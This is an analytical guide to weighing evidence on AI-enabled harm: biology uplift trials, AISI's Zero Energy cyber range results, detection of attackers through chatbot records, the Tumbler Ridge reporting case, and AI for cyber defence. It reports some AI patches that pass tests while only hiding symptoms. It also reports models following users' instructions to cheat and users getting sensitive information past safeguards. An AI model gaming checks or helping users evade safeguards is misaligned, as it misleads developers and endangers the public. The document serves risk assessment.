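An uplift trial gives some people an AI system and others ordinary tools, then compares how well they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked on five laboratory tasks for up to eight weeks. Three of the tasks formed the core of demanding biological work with both peaceful and harmful uses. Four of the 77 people who had AI models and the internet (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

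The comparison group determines what the result means. Hong and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random, so apart from access to AI, the groups should have differed only by chance. They also blocked AI tools for the internet group, including search engines' AI summaries. Four people in that group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. This design measures what AI as a whole adds to internet access. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what that model adds to the ones attackers can already download, so its comparison group should have access to those models too.

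The result may not apply to people with more training than the participants. Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, although half were studying or had studied a biological subject. A trained scientist would be better at asking precise questions and noticing wrong answers, so might gain more from the same model, but might gain less if they already knew the science. The participants were also paid volunteers. A determined attacker might persist for longer than eight weeks, but would probably not have a fully equipped laboratory.

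The choice of task can change the result. Hong and colleagues' participants had to choose their own materials from a stocked inventory and do the work by hand, without instructions. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours, and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had attempted. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. Most of the written questions were given to a group of only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI.

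Both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the quality of the models can't explain the different results. The most likely explanation is that people can learn to answer questions about laboratory work from a chatbot much more easily than they can learn to do the work. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a skilled person's hands are doing.

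How much AI appears to help also depends on which outcome the researchers measured. Completing the whole core sequence is close to what matters for a real project, but few people managed it, and a count of completions misses partial progress. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 stages, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results suggest some benefit, but a trial with many outcomes will usually produce a few favorable ones by chance, which is why Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began. That outcome should carry the most weight, with the others treated as clues.

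Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The work proved much harder than they expected, and the low completion rates left the trial with little power. They calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, or from five people out of 77 to nine or ten. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

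### What the null result does and does not show

"No significant difference" means that chance alone could easily have produced the results, not that AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise answer. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Still, it suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit on most tasks of this kind, and that a fivefold or tenfold benefit was unlikely. An analyst could use that range for the effect on one laboratory task in 2025, but not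 for the share of people able to carry out a whole attack, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. The 2025 models hindered volunteers by often giving wrong answers in a task that required careful analysis, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialized systems make fewer such errors. Users have also had more time to learn what to ask. The volunteers received four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image to the models, although that might have helped with hands-on work. These are reasons to expect more uplift today, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

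Better reasoning, however, doesn't automatically teach someone to work cleanly or to recognize when something looks wrong, and people who used the AI models more in the trial did no better on the one task for which the researchers could test this. Progress in mathematics and programming is therefore weak evidence that a novice would now succeed in a laboratory. The old result can't show whether current models are safe or dangerous. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would be far more informative than any reinterpretation of the 2025 data. Until someone does, a cautious analyst should allow for uplift above the 2025 range without assuming that it has happened.

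### Reading a capability test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the clearest recent capability test in cybersecurity on December 1, 2026. The test used a cyber range, a simulated network built for practicing attacks. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy did not contain a weak path for the models to find.

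| OpenAI model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but the next model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every finished run, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at about 60% lower cost and in about a third of the time. The two Astra models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network until April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did so in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

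Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to establish that GPT-6.2 Astra beats this range reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Its performance on other networks is more uncertain, because we can't tell from repeated attacks on one network how much harder or easier the next one would be.

Three conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. One was that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A customer using the public version would face refusals and monitoring, and AISI says the results don't reflect performance in public use. They are more relevant to an attacker who gets past the safeguards, steals the model, or later obtains an equally capable open-weight model.

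The simulated company also had no active defenders. In a real company, a security team might notice the intrusion during the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed, and cut off its access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that this would matter, because GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. But many companies have no one monitoring their networks at night, and for them the test may be a fairly good guide to how an attack would go.

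A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. An outside attacker would have had to gain that access first, so the success rates may be too high and the times and costs too low. The $168 also covers only the use of the model, not the cost of choosing a victim, hiding the attacker's identity or turning a break-in into money or disruption.

The results still justify a large revision to estimates of what AI can do without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same range, and AISI had expected the range to go unbeaten for much longer. But the results don't show what share of real companies an attacker could break into, or how much damage would follow. AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical," while Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. The two findings may be consistent,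 since "hardened" has no standard meaning and the evaluators tested attacks on different systems.

### Common errors

A high benchmark score does not guarantee success in the real world. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% in Irregular's network attack simulations but never broke into Zero Energy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The gap may be partly because the older flaws were easier, or because the model had learned published descriptions of them. Once a model scores 100%, the test also can't measure further progress. In *FrontierCyber*, Irregular explains that it now tests models on real systems with their normal defenses, without planted flaws or hints about where to look.

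Many alarming demonstrations don't compare AI with ordinary search tools. Hong and colleagues found that 69% of novices succeeded at one core task with AI, while 55% succeeded without it. If they had tested only the AI group, readers might have credited AI with the entire 69%. Similarly, a demonstration that a chatbot gives accurate dangerous information shows little about what AI adds if a search engine finds the same information in a few minutes.

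Testing a model without safeguards exaggerates what most users of a public model can do, and testing it with them may understate what a skilled or persistent attacker can do. Safeguards also vary a lot between models. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra, the more capable model, could therefore be less useful to some attackers. By contrast, in Zhang and colleagues' study of mid-2025 models, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite safeguards. The most useful evaluations test a model with and without safeguards and report how much effort it takes to get past them.

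Evidence also goes out of date quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on the company's hardest security tasks until mid-2025, then about 60% by late fall. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand has warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months, according to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). A study that took a year to design, run and publish may describe models that attackers no longer use. An old model's failure is especially weak evidence about what current models can do. Its successes usually remain relevant, because newer models can generally do at least as much if their safeguards allow it.

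Testers can underestimate even a current model if they give it too little computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time AISI multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, performance rose by a roughly constant amount, and AISI saw no sign of a limit. A test that stops after $10 of computing may therefore miss what a criminal group could do with $1,000, and a state can spend far more on a single target.

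## Judging whether AI makes attackers harder to detect or deter

A more capable attacker still has to avoid getting caught. Someone may notice the preparations in time for the authorities to stop the plot, or investigators may identify the attacker afterward. Later identification matters mainly for deterrence, because people who expect to stay anonymous have little reason to fear punishment. AI could make attackers harder to detect by replacing accomplices, shortening preparation or making it less clear who is responsible. It could also make them easier to detect, since people who plan an attack with a company's chatbot leave a written record on that company's computers.

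### Accomplices and time

In *Building on Clues*, American plots by individuals went ahead almost twice as often as plots by groups. This suggests, very roughly, that if AI had replaced every accomplice who might inform on a plot, leaving lone attackers with the same plans, almost twice as many of the group plots might have gone ahead. That estimate is probably too high, because individuals tend to choose simpler attacks, which are harder to detect with or without AI. The evidence that accomplices expose plots is strong, but there is no comparable data on plots in which AI took an accomplice's place.

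An attacker who confides in a chatbot instead of a friend or relative removes another common source of tips. If a company runs the chatbot, its staff may see what the attacker wrote, but they know much less about the person than a sister or a teacher would.

The argument about time is best supported for cyberattacks. Police rarely hear about an intrusion within the 15 hours or so that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into Zero Energy, so the target's own security staff have to notice it in time. The evidence is much weaker for physical attacks. AI saved novices several days on one laboratory task in Hong and colleagues' trial, but a chatbot can do little to speed up the delivery of equipment.

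Shorter preparation would also make prosecution harder. If a plot like the one against Fort Dix took three weeks instead of more than a year, the police would have to choose between arresting people on weak evidence and risking an attack. Some plotters arrested on weak evidence would go free or receive short sentences.

Investigators can save time with AI too, because it can translate messages, sort tips and search a seized phone much faster than officers can. Better sorting might have kept the authorities from dropping some clues, or failing to pass them on, before the attacks described in *Building on Clues*. But there is little public evidence that AI has prevented attacks this way. In 2025, 404 Media and Wired reported that some American police departments were paying for AI personas that pose as ordinary people online and talk to suspects. The personas had not led to any known arrests.

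### Records held by AI companies

When people use a chatbot through its developer's website, the developer can search their conversations and give those conversations to the police. OpenAI (2026) discloses user data to governments in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations and files, and disclosed data for 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026.

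These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users and aren't broken down by type of crime, but they show that investigators increasingly ask for such records. Police usually make these requests after they have a suspect or an account in mind, so the records help more with identifying and convicting attackers than with discovering them.

Developers have to look for misuse themselves in order to discover it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had found a spying campaign in which hackers used its Claude model against about 30 organizations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, closed the accounts and warned the victims, though a few of the intrusions had already succeeded. This is good evidence that a provider can catch even skilled attackers who work through its service. Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of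 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but that figure covers violations of every kind, so it is little help in estimating the number of dangerous users.

A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer leaves no record with the developer. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers will do this. They would need suitable hardware and would usually have to accept a somewhat weaker model. Governments and professional criminals are more likely to accept those drawbacks than a distressed teenager, so monitoring by providers probably works best against the least careful attackers.

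Whether a private model makes an attacker harder to detect also depends on what it replaces. Someone who asks a private model for advice is no harder to detect than someone who read a library book at home in 2010. But if the model replaces an accomplice, investigators lose a possible informant, and no company has a record that might make up for the loss. Other traces remain in both cases, such as purchases, travel, threats to other people and activity on the victim's network.

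### Automated attacks and attribution

Attacks could become harder to attribute when an AI agent carries them out. Investigators often recognize hackers by their tools, working hours and coding habits, and some of these differences may fade if many groups use the same model to write their code. Proving intent, which serious crimes usually require, could also become harder, because a defendant could claim that the agent went beyond its instructions. Both arguments are plausible, but there is little public evidence for them. Delegation may sometimes help prosecutors, since a person's written instructions to an agent record what they intended.

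*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses tracing agents to the people behind them by giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and logging what they do. An identifier would work somewhat like a license plate, letting a bank or website find out who is responsible for an agent. Criminals would not register their agents, so identifiers depend on enough websites turning unregistered agents away. They would do little against an intruder who breaks in without asking for access, and they could make legitimate anonymous use harder.

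How much a drop in the chance of arrest weakens deterrence depends on how high that chance was before. In the earlier example, a crime brings a gain of 100 and the punishment is a loss of 800, so the crime is worth committing if the chance of punishment is below 12.5%. If AI reduces that chance from 15% to 10%, the expected loss falls from 120 to 80 and a deterred person becomes an attacker. If AI reduces it from 3% to 2%, nothing changes, because the crime was already worth committing. Hackers in countries that won't extradite them are roughly in this second situation, so AI has little deterrence left to remove. The danger is greater for crimes that the police usually solve. Deterrence also weakens if people believe that AI will protect them, even if it won't.

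### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier but had not told the police.

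O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to inform the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning," which was its threshold. The messages described scenarios involving gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Logic. Some employees thought they pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*.

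After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT, she used a second account, although the company had a system for catching banned users who return. OpenAI found that account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already changed its criteria several months before the letter. Reviewers could now refer a case to the police even if the user had not discussed a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioral experts helped them with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. When Global News published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company had not said exactly when the change took effect. The date matters because, once it relaxed its criteria, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned, and a recheck before February might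 have brought this one to the attention of the police. According to Diab's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, OpenAI agreed to review past cases only in March, after the shooting. That spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

It isn't clear that a report would have prevented the shooting. Diab, a law professor, points out that the police already knew Van Rootselaar well. Officers had made several mental health calls to her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. They had also seized guns from the household, but the lawful owner petitioned to get them back. A call from OpenAI might have led officers to search the house, or they might have added it to her record and done nothing more.

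The automated filter found the right account, but the case stopped at human review, where people had to decide what the messages meant and whether they met the threshold. Hindsight makes that decision look easier than it was, because outsiders don't know how many other users sent similar messages, were banned by OpenAI, and never hurt anyone. The threshold was plainly too high if there were three such users, but the choice was much harder if there were thirty thousand.

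Families of the victims sued OpenAI in California in April, claiming that the company was negligent in not telling the authorities about the shooter's account (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). In September, school staff and students filed thirty more suits, adding to seven earlier ones (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026).

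British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco the same month. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. It also argues that a single phone call could have prevented the killings. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the other claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools.

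OpenAI has also resisted disclosing its records. In October it challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents about its policies and its dealings with the shooter, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On December 3 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, and ordered their release on December 8 with narrow redactions (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The conversations should make it easier to judge how clear the warning was in June 2025.

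### Why accurate filters produce false alarms

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when it searches a huge population for something rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a chatbot's 1 billion users are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 other users.

*true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90*

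*false alarms = 999,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 100,000*

Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. To make half the alarms genuine, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 100,000 to 90 without missing any more planners.

Human review can remove many of the false alarms. The last row of the table shows the results if reviewers recognize 90% of the real planners who reach them and clear 99% of the other people they review.

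| Invented stage | People planning an attack | Everyone else | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Referred after human review | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

If each review took half an hour, the company would need about 28 full-time reviewers for a year, which a large developer could easily afford. If every alarm went straight to the police instead, at ten hours per case, officers would spend about a million hours on them, or the yearly work of roughly 550 people. If reviewers screened the alarms first, the police would need only about six officers. The system would still miss 19 planners, strangers would read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people, and the police would investigate 1,000 of those people.

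Real filters would probably do worse. They would repeatedly flag the same innocent people, such as crime novelists and patients with frightening thoughts they will never act on. The 90% figure also holds only if nearly all planners reveal something to the chatbot. If half never mention the attack, even a perfect filter would miss that half.

The calculation is more favorable to defenders for cyberattacks. An attacker who runs an agent through a company's service carries out part of the attack there, so the company can look for the attack itself instead of guessing at the person's intentions. Misuse is also likely to be more common among users of a hacking tool than planned massacres are among all chatbot users. Suppose 1,000 of a million hacking-tool users are attackers and the filter is as accurate as before. It would then produce 900 true alarms and about 100 false ones. A false alarm rate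 of 1% may be more realistic, because legitimate security testers do much the same work as attackers. At that rate, about one alarm in 12 would still be genuine.

### A legal duty to report threats

False alarms are central to the argument over whether the law should require AI companies to report users who seem dangerous. At present OpenAI sets its own rules. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which trained staff assess accounts flagged by automated systems, and a small number of serious cases get a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

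Giansante argues for an enforceable duty to report, because a company that sets its own threshold faces no penalty for getting it wrong. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and health workers must report some dangerous patients. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for one national minimum threshold for all AI companies. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026). A common rule would at least stop companies from competing for users by promising to report less.

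Diab replies that AI companies lack the context that banks and doctors have. People constantly write about violence for novels and games or to vent their anger, and even clinicians who know a patient's history struggle to predict who will become violent. A company that feared being sued for staying silent would report too much. The police would then have to sort out ambiguous cases, and people might stop discussing painful thoughts with a chatbot.

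A legal duty to report can produce a large number of reports. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Reports about future violence would be wrong much more often, because they depend on predictions, whereas possessing abuse material is itself a crime and software can match many files against known images.

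Some evidence on the effects of reporting duties comes from psychotherapy. In 1976 California's highest court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, and many states adopted similar rules. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards compared states before and after such changes and found that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding in therapists or avoided treatment. The estimate depends on comparisons between states that differ in many other ways, and chatbots differ from therapists. Still, the finding gives some empirical support to the worry that reporting duties discourage people from speaking openly.

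Police visits carry risks. Futurism lists objections to OpenAI's practice of reporting users to the police, including that armed officers may be sent to someone in a mental health crisis. Malicious users might also impersonate an enemy and type threats into a chatbot so that police raid the enemy's home. These risks are a reason to check a user's identity and history before police visit.

As a compromise, companies could report to an independent body of threat assessors, who would decide what to pass on to the police. Canada's banks already report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency in this way. Diab accepts that such a body could reduce overreporting but objects that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. That is true, but OpenAI and other companies already scan conversations to enforce their own rules, so the new body would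 mostly change who judges the hardest cases. It could also ask the police what they already know about a person, if the law allowed it.

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told Global News that it's possible to protect people from imminent harm while respecting their privacy, if the thresholds are appropriate. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, supports regulating AI platforms but told The Logic that the government would have to define the threshold very narrowly.

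The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), now before parliament, would require certain chatbots to break off the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any," they use for notifying the police and how often they notify them. The bill's sections on chatbots do not require companies to notify the police. A parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

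The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes a broader duty. Companies that host users' information must promptly inform the authorities if they learn of something that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. How far this applies to private chatbot conversations is unsettled.

Publishing the number of referrals, and how many were justified, would be a useful first step under any of these approaches. Without those figures, a legislature can't tell whether a threshold produces ten false reports for each real one or ten thousand. A duty to report only after human review looks more defensible than a duty to report every alarm, since the invented example suggests that skipping the review causes most of the burden on the police. Neither duty would cover a model that someone runs at home.

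### Delegation and moral restraint

AI may also weaken the moral restraint that keeps most people from attacking anyone. A person who gives a machine a goal doesn't have to carry out the harmful acts, or even spell them out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested a mild version of this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). In the basic task, participants saw die rolls, reported the numbers, and earned more money for higher ones, so they could profit by lying.

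About 95% of people were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine report for them. About 75% of those who had to write explicit rules for the machine were honest, as were about half of those who chose its training examples. When people only set a dial between accuracy and profit, no more than 16% chose full honesty. Cheating was most common when people could get a dishonest result without stating exactly what they wanted done.

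In other experiments, participants wrote instructions for either a human helper or a large language model. They did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people. But human helpers refused most instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models followed most of them. Explicit bans on cheating in the task made the models follow these instructions less often but usually did not stop them entirely. A person asked to help with an attack may therefore prevent harm by refusing, as well as by informing the police. Developers train models much harder to refuse violent requests than to refuse lies about dice, so these rates don't show how often models would help with attacks.

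The results are weak evidence of how many people would become violent. The lies earned small sums and hurt nobody the participants could see, and many otherwise decent people tell such lies. A dial lets someone profit from a lie without admitting to it, whereas a person planning mass murder has already accepted the aim. The findings apply better to cybercrime, where an extortionist can tell an agent to make as much money as possible and never have to think about the hospital whose computers stop working.

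Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s came closer to physical harm. Volunteers were led to believe they were giving another person increasingly painful electric shocks. Of the 40 who operated the switch themselves, 26 continued to the highest level, compared with 37 of the 40 who did a minor supporting task while someone else operated it. Some volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, and all were following an experimenter's orders rather than pursuing their own plan. The results support the idea that distance from an act weakens restraint, but they do not show how many more people would start an attack because a machine could carry it out. An analyst could reasonably assume a small increase in motivation for cybercrime and none for mass killing, then check how much the answer changes if that assumption is wrong.

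## Judging what AI adds to defenders

The AI skills that help an intruder also help the people who protect the target. To judge how much AI helps defenders, an analyst compares what they can do with and without it, then checks how many of them use it. Cybersecurity is a good place to start because some developers publish counts of the flaws they find and fix.

### What AI can improve

AI can help defenders find and fix flaws, notice intrusions, and respond and recover.

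Defenders find and fix flaws before an attack. Most software contains mistakes. A mistake that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability, and an update that removes it is called a patch. An AI agent can read a program's code, guess where a mistake might be, and run the program to see if it's there. It can then write and test a patch. It can also check an organization's settings, such as who may open which files. This work is tedious rather than difficult. Lohn notes that the main US government guidance on securing information systems is almost 500 pages long. Fewer flaws and better settings reduce the share of attempts that succeed.

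Defenders who notice an intrusion early can stop it before it does much harm. Networks produce more alerts than most security teams can read, so companies discard much of the data. AI can examine more of this data, including at night.

Responding means cutting off infected computers and removing the intruder, and recovering means restoring systems from backups. Both reduce the damage each attack does. AI can speed up both, but Lohn warns that automation could also make recovery harder. If a factory replaces its manual controls with an AI system, nobody can run the machines by hand when an attacker disables that system.

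### How AI changes the old arguments

Lohn considers how AI might affect each of the nine published arguments that cyber conflict favors defense and the nine that it favors offense. The table lists the eight arguments that AI seems likely to change most.

| Argument | Side it favors | How AI changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders design and configure their own systems | Defense | Stronger, because small organizations can get expert help |
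| Defenders can watch their own networks | Defense | Stronger, because AI can investigate far more alerts, though attackers may be able to deceive it |
| Attackers must get through every layer of defense | Defense | Stronger or weaker, depending on which side AI speeds up more |
| Attacks take time | Defense | Weaker, because AI speeds up slow work such as finding flaws |
| Attackers need only one success | Offense | Stronger, because AI allows many more attempts |
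| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Offense | Stronger, because attackers can adopt new tools while defenders wait for approval |
| Defenders must keep their systems running | Offense | Weaker, if AI can show quickly that an update is safe to install |
| Targets are easier to find than attackers | Offense | Weaker, because more attacks leave more traces for AI to connect |

Layers of defense magnify an improvement by either attackers or defenders. A hypothetical company has three layers, each of which stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, so one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If AI doubles the attacker's chance of passing each layer, from 10% to 20%, eight attempts in 1,000 get through. If better defenses instead halve that chance, from 10% to 5%, only one in 8,000 does.

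The risk of a breach also depends on the number of attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, attackers who try 100 times have about a 10% chance of getting in at least once, and those who try 1,000 times have about a 63% chance. To cut that 63% to about 10%, the company would have to let through only one attempt in 10,000. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the company learns nothing from the failures, but a failed attack often reveals the attacker's methods.

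Lohn has since argued in an op-ed that AI threatens layered defense because the strategy breaks down against attackers who adapt and operate on a large scale. *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, summarizes the op-ed.

How much AI helps defenders also depends on whether they find the same flaws as attackers. Lohn imagines a defensive system that finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and an offensive one that finds only a thousand. The attacker may still have a way in if the defender missed even one of those thousand, but has none left to use if the defender fixed them all.

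Lohn wrote in April 2025, when AI was often too unreliable to work alone, and made many of the predictions conditional on AI reaching the level of human experts. AISI's tests suggest that it has now reached that level in at least some kinds of attack. The results of the AI Cyber Challenge and Mozilla's work on Firefox show how much it has improved at finding and fixing flaws.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

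DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Competitors built systems that had to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organizers planted most of the flaws and modeled many on old ones. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or misbehave. Patches earned about three times as many points as proofs because they are more useful to developers.

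According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). A year earlier, the semifinalists had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws, so older accounts give lower percentages. The finalists patched 80% of the flaws they found, though one passage on DARPA's corrected page gives this figure as 68%, which is the share of all planted flaws.

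The organizers' slides, in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, define the average cost of about $152 as the cost per successful task. A task could be proving a flaw, patching it, checking a report or linking related findings, so the figure is not the average cost of a finished patch.

The teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. In *SoK*, a study of the competition based on its records and the teams' code, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 flaws, 12 of which the teams patched.

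The same study shows that a patch can pass automatic tests and still be wrong. The researchers gave two simpler AI agents the inputs that triggered the planted flaws and asked them to write patches. Two people reviewed every patch that passed the tests and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%). Some patches hid the symptom without removing the cause, such as by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that would otherwise run forever. Another stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colors at the edges. Both agents used a model from early 2025, so today's error rates are probably lower, but developers still need a way to catch the mistakes that their tests miss.

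Reliability was also a problem. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the 143-hour final. A single basic technique could find about half of the planted flaws, and Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system that applied such techniques reliably would have ranked in the top three. The competition shows that AI could find and fix many flaws cheaply in 2025, but not that ordinary developers could run these systems. Each team had up to $135,000 worth of computing and AI credits, and each system needed software that the organizers had already prepared for automatic testing.

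### Firefox

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, has gone further by fixing many flaws in software that people use every day. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Outsiders reported another 41 of the 423, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 through a mixture of AI and older methods.

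Some of the flaws had survived for 15 or 20 years in code that people and automated tools had searched many times. But The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw Mozilla had seen. AI helped by finding flaws faster and in greater numbers, which is also how it helps professional attackers.

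Mozilla's results depended on its testing system and staff as well as a better model. Mozilla had tried AI code reviews for years, but older models raised too many false alarms. Its newer system makes the AI build and run a test that demonstrates each bug, so engineers don't waste time on speculative reports. Mozilla connected this system to its normal process for removing duplicate reports, ranking bugs and releasing fixes. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases. An organization with the same model but no such staff would mostly have ended up with a long list of unfixed bugs.

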